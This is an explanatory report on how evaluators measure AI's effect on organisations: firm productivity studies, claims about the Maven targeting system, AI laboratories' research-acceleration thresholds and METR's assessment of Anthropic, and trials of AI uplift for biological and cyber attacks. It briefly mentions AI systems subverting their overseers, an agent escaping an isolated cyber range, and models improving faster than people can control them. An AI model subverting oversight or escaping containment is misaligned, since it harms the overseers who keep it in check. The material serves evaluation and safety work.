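The method can cope with better firms adopting first, provided their lead is steady. It fails when they are also improving faster. Suppose AI has no effect at all, and the better firms adopt it at the start of the third year:

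| Output | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better firms | 100 | 110 | 120 |
| Other firms | 80 | 82 | 84 |

Between years 2 and 3, the better firms gain 10 and the others gain 2, so the estimated effect of AI is 8. The same calculation for years 1 and 2, before anyone had AI, also gives 8, which shows that the estimate is wrong. Researchers should always run this check, and the result should be close to zero. He and colleagues found no significant difference in trend before adoption, even though early adopters had been far more productive than their coworkers.

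The check can't detect other changes that coincide with adoption. For example, developers may try a new tool because they have just started a busy project. Demirer and colleagues tested for this by repeating their analysis on two products without AI. They found no lasting effect from GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, but a lasting 23% rise in commits after developers adopted Docker, which packages software. The 109% found for supervised agents is well above both.

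Finding true non-adopters is also difficult. Demirer and colleagues compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because many of the adopters' contemporaries were probably using AI without it being recorded. With this comparison, other changes between the two years can look like effects of AI. A different study, by He and colleagues, used 113 developers with no recorded AI use as a comparison group, but 36 of them had submitted at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-written.

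With this comparison group, He and colleagues estimate that a developer's output rose by about 12% on adopting AI and reached about 50% above its old level as use accumulated. The size of the increase is uncertain. It averages 22% over all the months of AI use, but falls to between 14% and 18% under two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, and chance could explain an increase in that range. Those methods may be too strict, since hardly anyone was left to compare with by early 2026.

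The rest of the doubling in the company's output occurred across all employees in the same months. Better models, automated reviewers or pressure from the target could each have contributed, and one company's records cannot separate their effects. He and colleagues therefore estimate that AI multiplied the company's output by between 1.5 and 2.09. Even 1.5 would be too high if adopters' extra pull requests delayed their colleagues' work in the review queue. Records from similar companies that introduced AI at other times would narrow the range. This company also did not limit spending on AI tools, so most firms should expect a smaller effect.

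### Why effects can arrive late

McElheran and colleagues found a *productivity J-curve* among American manufacturers, in which productivity dipped before it rose. Economists including Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson have argued that part of such a dip can come from what firms leave out of their accounts.

Suppose 100 people at a firm each produce one unit a month. For six months, they spend a tenth of their time retraining and rewriting procedures, while AI makes the remaining time 4% more productive. Recorded output falls to 93.6 units a month. Then everyone returns to normal work and output rises to 115, which makes up the 38.4 lost units in less than three months. The early records understate productivity because they don't count the better procedures as output, and the later ones overstate it because they leave out the work that went into those procedures. If the firm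 had logged the hours spent on reorganising, an evaluator could have seen the 4% gain from the start.

A late gain can come from better tools rather than from reorganisation. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, a coding agent, Demirer and colleagues found that the effect held fairly steady for months and then rose sharply when the Opus 4.5 model came out in November 2025. Autocomplete in 2022 ran on a single model throughout, and its effect did not grow. A study by He and colleagues instead found that gains grew with a developer's accumulated use, with no clear extra gain for AI users after new models came out. But only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last of those releases, so the study could easily have missed an extra gain.

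If gains have grown because firms are still learning to use AI, the gains will continue to grow even with today's models. If they have grown because models have improved, an organisation that adopts AI late may catch up quickly.

### What surveys of firms find

Surveys cover far more firms in much less detail. For *Firm Data on AI*, published in February 2026, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of firms used AI, but more than 80% reported that it had not affected their productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, firms expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

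Evidence on how AI affects staffing varies by country. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies finding that American companies that adopted AI reduced their hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 by 13%, while effects in Denmark were below 1%. Productivity gains in the same review were 20% to 60% in controlled trials and 15% to 30% in field experiments, far above what most executives report.

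Light use probably explains much of the difference. *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) cites monitoring data in which 57% of AI users spent less than 1% of their working hours in AI tools, or under 24 minutes of a 40-hour week. An executive would also struggle to distinguish a 1% gain from a year's normal variation. Surveys are therefore useful for estimating AI's effect on the average firm so far. A safety evaluator usually wants to know what a determined organisation could do with AI, and an average over many light users will understate that.

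### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps uses the Maven Smart System, software that gathers images and other sensor data, highlights possible targets and passes requests to strike them up the chain of command. According to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the corps matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell with about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the earlier cell.

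That would be a hundredfold saving in staff, but Probasco gives no source for either number and doesn't say what "performance" means. The brief is about how the army and its contractors developed the software. It draws on unattributed interviews, mostly with people involved in the project, and a visit to one exercise.

Probasco's figure of 2,000 may be the staff of the whole air operations centre, not just a targeting cell. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an official summary of the air war, records 1,966 staff at the centre on 21 March 2003. Orban, in *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, an Air Force article from the war, describes the cell for urgent targets as one part of that centre. The centre oversaw about 1,800 aircraft and 41,000 flights in a month, as well as 842 missions against urgent or mobile targets. If the figure does cover the whole centre,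 the brief compares 20 people doing one job with a staff of 2,000 who spread their work across many.

A newer claim has a similar problem. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war in Iran, ten times what was possible before. That implies an earlier limit of about 100 a day. But the Air Force summary lists nearly 20,000 aim points struck in 30 days in 2003, or about 660 a day. The two counts may be compatible, because one target can have several aim points, but we can't tell without a definition of a target.

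A proper comparison would give targeting cells with and without Maven the same simulated targets, sensor data and deadline. The cells without Maven would have other modern software, because communications and satellites have also improved since 2003. Researchers would vary the size of the cells without Maven to find how many people match a 20-person cell that has it. They would score wrong identifications and unlawful targets as well as speed, and count the contractors and distant analysts who support each cell. If it took 60 people without Maven to match 20 with it, Maven would reduce the staff needed by a factor of three. Maven may well reduce the staff needed by a lot, but the published evidence is not enough to tell whether the factor is nearer 3 or 100.

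### How records mislead

A count becomes less reliable once people know that their managers are watching it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Developers with a target for the number of pull requests can split one change into three. He and colleagues looked for such splitting and found that pull requests had become larger. The median grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. These checks make simple gaming unlikely, but they don't measure whether the work was worth doing. Pull requests that fixed bugs grew faster than those that added features, and some of the bugs may have come from AI-written code. The same doubts apply to the code counts that AI companies publish about themselves.

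Measures of use are a poor substitute for measures of output. Young points out that Microsoft's Copilot dashboard counts anyone who has used the assistant at least once in the past 28 days as an active user. Even heavy use can coincide with small gains. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States but has raised programmers' output by only 3.6%, and that nearly all of the benefit has gone to experienced programmers.

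Self-reported time savings need checking against other evidence. If 100 employees each report saving five hours a week, the firm should have gained 500 hours a week, equivalent to more than 12 full-time staff. Those hours should show up as more output, better work, shorter days or fewer people. If an evaluator can find none of these, the staff have probably overestimated their savings, as the developers in METR's first trial did, or spent the time on work the firm doesn't measure.

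Changes in staff can also raise average output per developer when nobody works any faster. Suppose a firm has five junior developers who each make 10 changes a month and five senior ones who each make 30. If the juniors leave and the firm doesn't replace them, average output rises from 20 to 30, while total output falls from 200 to 150. This risk is greater where firms that adopt AI also hire fewer young people. He and colleagues addressed it by following the 246 developers who were active both in early 2025 and in April 2026. Their output rose by a factor of 2.15, slightly more than the company's average, so turnover does not explain the doubling.

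## AI laboratories, where a threshold is already set for the organisation

AI companies have set thresholds for the speed of their own research. If AI speeds up AI research, better models arrive sooner and may speed up the research again, until models improve faster than people can test or control them. The organisation being measured is the company itself, and most of the evidence is in its private records.

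### The thresholds at three companies

Anthropic's early-warning threshold is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, which in practice means asking whether AI has doubled the pace.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High threshold for AI research if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of full automation would be a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

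Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework has one critical level for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates. Another covers AI that can do the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at about the same cost. An earlier version gave a doubling as an example of substantial acceleration, but the September version has no number.

OpenAI's High level is probably well below a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Suppose the assistant made each researcher effectively twice as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, research with the same computing power would be about 1.46 times as fast (2^0.55). A third of AI progress comes from larger training runs, so overall progress would be only about 1.3 times as fast. A company could therefore be past OpenAI's first threshold, close to Anthropic's and far from OpenAI's second.

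### What it means to double the pace

The pace has doubled when one year brings as much progress as two years used to. Anthropic's policy of March 2025 measured progress in effective training compute, the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better methods. It estimated that effective training compute grew about 35-fold a year between early 2018 and early 2024. Fitting two such years into one would square the yearly growth to 35 × 35, or more than 1,000-fold.

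This claim is about the whole company because no individual produces a model. A researcher who codes twice as fast still waits for computers to run the experiment, for colleagues to decide what goes into the next model and for the training run to finish. The pace of progress can also double without anyone working faster, for example if the company finds a better way to train models. There is no equivalent of Anthropic that works without AI, so the company's pace has to be compared with its own past.

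The 2025 wording also concerned the world's most capable model, whichever company had made it. Progress across the whole field has sped up before. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, began rising 90% faster in April 2024. It links this to models trained to reason step by step before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused it. A threshold that counted any doubling in the pace of progress, whatever the cause, would nearly have been met in 2024 with almost no help from AI.

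### What the companies count

Anthropic's best-known indicator is the eightfold rise in the code each engineer merges per day, which the company calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa's models all estimate that researchers' output more than doubled, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

Staff estimates are another indicator. In March 2026, according to gentic.news, Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and the median respondent estimated about four times the output with Mythos Preview. Respondents could have understood "output" in several ways. Greenblatt, at Redwood Research, suggests asking more precisely whether the company would be equally happy if it lost all its AI but its technical staff could do four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt thought at the time that the answer was very unlikely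 to be yes. Even if it were, AI progress would be only about 1.75 times as fast, because computing power would not have grown to match.

Anthropic also tests whether its models have good judgement about research. When the best model and a person each chose the next step in a research session, the model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The test covers only one decision at a time, but it measures something closer to the bottleneck in research than a count of code does, since a researcher with plenty of code still has to decide what to try.

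The newest indicator is an index of research automation. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own Claude models did much of the rating behind the index, so the estimate is partly a self-assessment.

The rater may give Claude too much credit. If it credited Claude with a tenth of the work that people had led, and missed a tenth of the work that Claude had led, it would report a true share of 20% as 26%. But the same rater would have reported at least 10% in February, when the index was below 1%, so a constant error of this kind can't explain the rise. An error that grows with Claude's involvement could explain it, because more work now falls between these two categories, with a person choosing the question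 and Claude doing everything else.

The share of work that AI leads also doesn't show how much faster the work goes. Suppose the 26% had taken 26% of people's time and now takes none, while everything else takes as long as before. By Amdahl's law, the work would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because supervision takes time. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's projection that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The projection extends a few months of data, and the last tasks to be automated may well be the hardest.

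OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes a test made up of 20 research and engineering problems, each of which had delayed a major project at the company by at least a day. This is a sensible way to choose tasks, because solving a problem that delays a whole project is worth more than speeding up work that wasn't holding the project up. However, the model works on each problem alone, so a higher score doesn't show that OpenAI's projects now finish sooner.

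Alan Chan and co-authors, in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), propose that companies track a wider set of measures. One is the share of research spending that goes to computing and other capital rather than people, which should rise as AI takes over work. Another is how researchers divide their time, which would also help to choose between Amdahl's law and the economists' formulas. They also want counts of incidents in which AI systems subvert the people overseeing them, and evidence on whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research. Pace alone is an incomplete measure of danger, because a company could double its pace and remain fairly safe if oversight kept up.

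### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published the most thorough outside measurement of an AI laboratory so far. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main details. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and occupied the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time METR employees. METR held about 15 interviews and examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

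*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released, but neither asked for nor received access to the models. METR dated each model from the day most employees could use it. This choice matters because a model can help build its successor for months before the public hears of it, and some models are never released.

The central measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. Its scores come from item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. In its usual form:

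chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply success depends on the gap between them. The method can compare models run on different tests if enough of the tests overlap. According to the technical summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The analyst then plots each model's score against its date, fits one straight line before a break point and another after it, and divides the second slope by the first.

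METR put the break at October 2025 and found that scores had since risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). A user of the forum LessWrong reads the newer trend on METR's graph as about 29 points a year (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*). The older trend must then have been about 15 points a year, so the last year brought nearly two years' progress at the earlier rate.

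The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models or the shape of the scale. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

The assumptions have so much influence because capability has no natural unit. By the formula above, going from 98% to 99% on a benchmark counts for as much as going from 50% to 67%. If the hardest tasks are closer together in difficulty than the analyst assumed, and the latest year's gain was 20 points rather than 29, the ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.3. Saturation makes this worse. When models solve nearly every task, a handful of faulty questions can determine whether a new model appears slightly or much better, and METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks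 are increasingly saturated. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update of 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also warns that such capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

The ratio also depends on which models are included. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A slow stretch at Anthropic before October 2025 would also inflate the ratio. If the company's normal pace was 18 points a year instead of 15, a pace of 29 would be 1.6 times as fast.

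It is unclear whether Anthropic's line became steeper, jumped, or did both. Claude Mythos belongs to a family of larger models than its predecessors, and a larger model can raise scores once without changing the pace afterwards. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also matches the data quite well. In that case, the first year's gain might still be 29 points, made up of a 4.5-point jump and 24.5 points of steady progress, but the next year's would be only 24.5. METR's data on newer, unreleased models are evidence against a jump with no change in slope, but they are much less useful for distinguishing a doubling of the slope from a smaller increase plus a jump.

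After weighing the index with everything else they had seen, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team said that 1.3 times or three times would not have been surprising. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and Epoch AI similarly warned that the acceleration of 2024 might not extend to tasks where correctness is harder to check.

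According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had shortly before published lower figures for the speed-up. The system card for Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier, put it at 1.5 or more, and the card for a Haiku model put it at about 1.7. Mowshowitz attributes the increase to 1.9 to the addition of recent internal models. Part of the difference between the three figures therefore reflects better data rather than an actual speed-up at the company.

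### Why staff feel 12 times faster

In October, Anthropic employees also voted by emoji in informal Slack polls on how much the company's best internal model had sped up their own work. The average vote was roughly 12-fold. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

The polls and the index measure different things. Employees answering the polls were thinking of a working day, while the index measures how quickly the company's models improve from month to month. One researcher told METR that implementing an idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never happened, and that people now try far more of them. That researcher may well implement ideas 12 times faster, but each idea still has to wait for computing power, and most research ideas don't work.

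Several things could explain the gap between 12 and 2. If people are 12 times faster at half of their work and no faster at the rest, Amdahl's law makes them 1.85 times faster overall. A few extreme votes can also raise an average. If four people vote for 4 and one votes for 44, the average is 12. People also misjudge their own speed, as the developers in METR's first trial did.

The two figures can both be true. Suppose AI alone has made progress 1.8 times as fast, and that a third of the original progress came from larger training runs, which have continued at their old pace. The rest, which comes from research, must then be going 2.2 times as fast. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour and no extra computing power, researchers would have to be effectively 4.2 times as fast. Across Greenblatt's plausible range of exponents, the required speedup falls from 14 times at 0.3 to 3 times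 at 0.7. A company whose research depends mainly on computing power could therefore have staff who are 12 times faster and models that improve only twice as fast. The polls don't show whether Anthropic is such a company.

The 12 and the 4 from March also can't be compared to show that AI's help tripled in seven months. The 12 is an average of emoji votes about speed, the 4 is a median estimate of output, and they concern different models.

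### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

A steeper line shows that something changed but doesn't identify the cause. Anthropic was already hiring people and buying computing power before October 2025, and its scores rose at a steady rate. Continued growth in those inputs at the old rate should have kept the line straight. The bend must therefore come from an input that started growing faster or from a new one.

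METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it is much less certain about what did. It judged that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. This estimate is subjective, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the cause. One of them told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

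Ruling out training compute leaves the computing power used for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers faster, a company has a strong incentive to buy more computers to run the extra experiments. Counting that expansion separately would bring AI's share below half. In Greenblatt's formula, research goes twice as fast if researchers' effective speed and the computing power for experiments both double. Doubling researchers' speed alone would make it 1.46 times as fast, which accounts for less than half of the increase.

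Whether this is an objection to METR's 80% depends on what the figure is used for. AI indirectly caused the part of the acceleration that came from the extra computers if Anthropic bought them because AI had made them more useful, but not if it would have bought them anyway. For a warning threshold, which is about what happens when AI is added to the process, it seems better to count this indirect effect. Tadepalli's way is better for choosing a policy, since it shows that limits on experimental computing could slow the process down.

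Another possible explanation is that Anthropic started large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, points out that the acceleration of 2024 was an acceleration at OpenAI, which led the field in reasoning models at the time. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025, when their slope roughly doubled, as OpenAI's had. On this view, each company has sped up once, for the same reason, and it would be odd to credit coding agents with Anthropic's acceleration when nobody credited them with OpenAI's.

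This is a serious alternative for late 2025, and it is consistent with METR's view of that period. It explains less about October 2026 if METR is right that AI's contribution has grown since. Suppose that in late 2025 other factors added 10 points a year to the pace and AI added 4, raising it from 15 to 29. If AI now adds 11 and the other factors still add 10, the pace should have risen to 36. If it stayed near 29 instead, the other factors' contribution must have fallen to about 3. A fit with a single break has one slope for the whole year, so it can't show whether this happened.

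More data would help to separate the two explanations. If a change in training method caused the bend, the trend should now continue in a straight line, whereas growing help from AI should produce further bends as models improve. The effect of AI's help should also be largest in the stages of research that use it most, but METR did not publish figures for individual stages. It reported that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life".

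### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Anthropic asks whether AI itself has doubled the pace, so the table multiplies the total increase by the share due to AI.

| Pace compared with before | Share of the increase due to AI | Pace with AI's contribution alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 80% | 1.24 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.8 |
| 2.25 | 80% | 2 |
| 3 | 80% | 2.6 |

METR's central figures give 1.8, just short of a doubling, but well within the range of error.

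Anthropic stated publicly in its August 2026 Risk Report, which covers February to July, that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A commentary for security specialists, also titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently than before, partly because its best task-based tests had become saturated.

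The private version, which METR read, was less definite. As Brinsa recounts, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

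METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the main assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the early-warning threshold had already been crossed. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that, judging by the assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company appears to have crossed it.

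The disagreement is mostly about what to do when the estimate is close to the threshold, and less about the estimate itself. If the best estimate is 1.9 with a standard error of 0.4, the true value is probably below 2, but there is a 40% chance that it is not. When OpenAI had similar doubt about Astra and cyberattacks, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. Anthropic would have done better to follow the same rule, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. Crossing the threshold would not by itself have made the July models dangerous, and METR did not think it had.

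METR (2026) had been more critical of Anthropic's February risk report, finding in May that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. The report also did not address the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it. The August report did address acceleration directly, so METR and Anthropic now disagree much less on this point.

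### What outsiders can check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in METR's assessment, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions and could say where a redaction mattered. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

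Outsiders can therefore check roughly half of the argument. Scores for released models are public, and nostalgebraist could see the change of late 2025 in them without any internal data. But Mowshowitz concedes that someone with only the public models could argue that Mythos was a single step up and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. The evidence against this comes from internal models, which METR could plot but not describe. The 80% is even harder to check, because it depends on measures inside the company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which also depends on internal measures. This may be the most important finding for an organisation-level claim, and the analysis behind it is among the parts that Anthropic removed.

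Anthropic also decided what METR could examine. Midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how its computing power was divided between safety and capabilities. Without that check, outsiders cannot tell whether safety research is speeding up along with the rest. Alan Chan and co-authors want companies to report this, among other things. METR's own incentives also need scrutiny. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. The assessment appeared as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report.

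Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check, but argued that the details could show rivals how to go faster. A public account of what works would speed up the whole field, but a government body or a second evaluator could read the unredacted version in confidence and report whether it supports the estimate of 2 and the share of 80%. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should subpoena that version.

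## Testing harmful capability in groups without causing harm

Evaluators can't measure a group's ability to make a weapon by letting it make one, so they have to use a stand-in for the harmful result, such as a written plan, a harmless task with similar steps, an attack on an isolated network, a discussion exercise or the record of a real crime. Each stand-in leaves out part of what the real group would have to do, and AI may help with that part much more or much less than with the rest.

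### Plans written by small teams

RAND ran the best-known early test of groups, reported in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Small teams, called cells, played attackers and planned biological attacks on paper. Each cell had three people, ideally a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew language models well. Twelve such "red" cells worked on four scenarios, with attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one cell had only the internet, and two also had a language model from summer 2023. The cells had seven weeks, and each member could work for up to 80 hours.

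Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They first scored the plans alone, then met for two days. For each plan, the expert with the lowest score explained it first and the one with the highest score replied, and after a discussion everyone gave a final score. This is a form of the *Delphi method*, a structured way of collecting and revising expert judgements. The researchers then combined the two kinds of score:

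viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

Multiplying the scores stops a high score from hiding a low one. One cell scored 4.5 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, so its viability score was 2.4, whereas an ordinary average would have been 2.9.

| Cells | Relevant experience | Access | Average viability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 red | Mixed research backgrounds | Internet only | 3.52 |
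| 4 red | Mixed research backgrounds | Internet and model A | 3.64 |
| 4 red | Mixed research backgrounds | Internet and model B | 2.96 |
| 2 "crimson" | Operations, but little biology or AI | Internet and one model each | 1.69 |
| 1 "black" | AI, but no biology or operations | Internet and model B | 5.24 |

Red cells with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). The experts did not judge any plan satisfactory. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not help plan such an attack.

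Twelve cells are too few to show that the models made no difference. The published scores imply that the true effect could range from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of 0.8. A gain of 0.8 is a tenth of the scale, which *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* would count as large enough to matter. Detecting it reliably would take about 20 cells with a model and 20 without, a total of 120 people working up to 80 hours each.

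Who was in a cell seemed to matter more than whether it had access to a model. The black cell wrote the highest-scoring of the 15 plans, and the researchers credited its careful reading of published papers rather than the model. But it finished late, so only four experts scored its plan, and they never met to discuss it. When experts met to discuss the other plans, the scores fell by more than half a point on average, over twice the measured effect of AI.

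The study also could not show whether AI could replace a member of a red cell, because every cell had three people. Model A refused many questions, so its result reflects its safeguards as well as its knowledge. Nobody had to recruit members, buy equipment or hide from the police, and nobody did laboratory work, so the study did not test how AI affects those parts of an organisation's work.

A test that leaves out the laboratory work can miss part of AI's effect, because a group must both write a workable plan and carry it out. Suppose AI raises the chance of a workable plan from 20% to 40%, and the group can carry out one workable plan in twenty. Its overall chance of success rises from 1% to 2%. If AI also doubles the chance of carrying out a workable plan, the chance of success rises to 4%. Experts scoring only the plans would see the same improvement in both cases.

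Other RAND researchers were soon less reassuring. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. They relied on examples of what models can do rather than a new trial of teams, so their conclusion is about newer models' knowledge, not how much a group would gain from using them.

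Few published studies since RAND's have had teams plan an attack. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports one in which pairs of people had six hours to plan a fictitious biological or chemical attack. Some pairs had no formal training and others had some scientific or operational experience. Experts again used a Delphi process to score the plans, and the researchers found no significant uplift. Each pair had at most 12 person-hours, compared with up to 240 for a RAND cell, so the pairs had little chance to divide up the work, which is what makes a group useful.

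Larger and newer studies have gone back to testing individuals. The 527 "red teams" in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* were 527 people working alone. Some wrote a plan with AI from the start, some wrote one without it, and others wrote one without it, then revised it with AI on a second day. Experts who did not know which plans had involved AI found a material gain only for radiological weapons. A repeat test after the developer added safeguards no longer found a material gain there.

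The separate score for revising a plan is especially relevant to organisations, because established groups often already have a plan. Under the framework, a gain is material only if AI helps people both write new plans and improve old ones. A model that could only improve existing plans would therefore not count as providing a material gain, even if it greatly helped established groups. An evaluator concerned about such groups should judge the two gains separately.

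Another risk in reading null results is concluding more than the trial tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a November 2026 trial comparing how well two models, Beam and Kimi K3, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus. Despite the small sample and one extreme result, the report concludes that neither model offers material uplift. Showing this would require a comparison with people working without either model. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an *equivalence test*, which checks whether the data rule out any effect above a limit set in advance. RAND's data would fail such a test if that limit were half a point.

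### Harmless tasks in real laboratories

Evaluators can test execution with a proxy task, a harmless task that needs the same skills and organisation as the harmful one. Romero-Severson and colleagues, who had novices make bacteria produce a harmless protein, list five requirements for a good proxy, in order of importance:

1. It is safe, even if a participant makes any likely mistake.
2. Few or no people can complete it without AI.
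3. It represents what the actor in question would need to do, with the equipment that actor would have.
4. It divides into segments, so that someone who fails one can still try the next.
5. Its results depend on measurements rather than an observer's opinion.

The second and third requirements can conflict. The Los Alamos task represented a real procedure, but some people completed it without AI. The researchers suggest making such tasks harder by limiting the time, leaving out reagents or mislabelling samples. These changes are reasonable if the real actor would face similar obstacles, but otherwise the test measures how well AI solves problems that the evaluator invented.

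Laboratory work exposes errors that experts might not notice in a plan. Early in the Los Alamos study, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak often told people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button, an instruction that might look sensible on paper.

A proxy task for a group must also require members to pass work to one another. One person could grow the bacteria, a second extract the protein and a third measure it. In half of the groups, members could talk freely, and in the other half they could exchange only samples and short written notes, as members of a secret programme might. Randomly giving AI to half of the groups of each kind would show whether it helps more when people can't consult colleagues. That seems plausible, since a member who can't ask a specialist could ask the model instead, but no published trial has settled the question.

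### Cyber ranges and tabletop exercises

In cybersecurity, evaluators can come closer to measuring the real outcome. A *cyber range* is an isolated computer network for practising attack and defence. It might copy a company's network, with simulated employees, invented customer records and a team of defenders. Attackers who steal the invented records do nearly everything a real theft requires, but nobody loses anything. Researchers can give AI to randomly chosen attacking teams, give every team an identical network, and record how far each team gets, how long it takes and whether the defenders notice.

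A cyber range still leaves out much of what a criminal organisation does, such as recruiting people, laundering money and avoiding arrest. The copied network may also be harder to attack than a real one, if it has fewer forgotten machines and distracted employees, or easier, if its defenders are less watchful. Isolating the range from real networks matters more when the attackers are AI agents, because an agent that finds a way out could attack a real company by mistake.

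Security contests are similar to cyber ranges but simpler. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 of the 95 participants in a 24-hour university contest with 17 new challenges. As the contest went on, teams delegated larger parts of the work to an AI assistant. Poor instructions from people often limited the results more than the model's reasoning did. The researchers also tested 12 combinations of agent software and model on the same challenges. The best combination scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams, and cost $96 in model fees.

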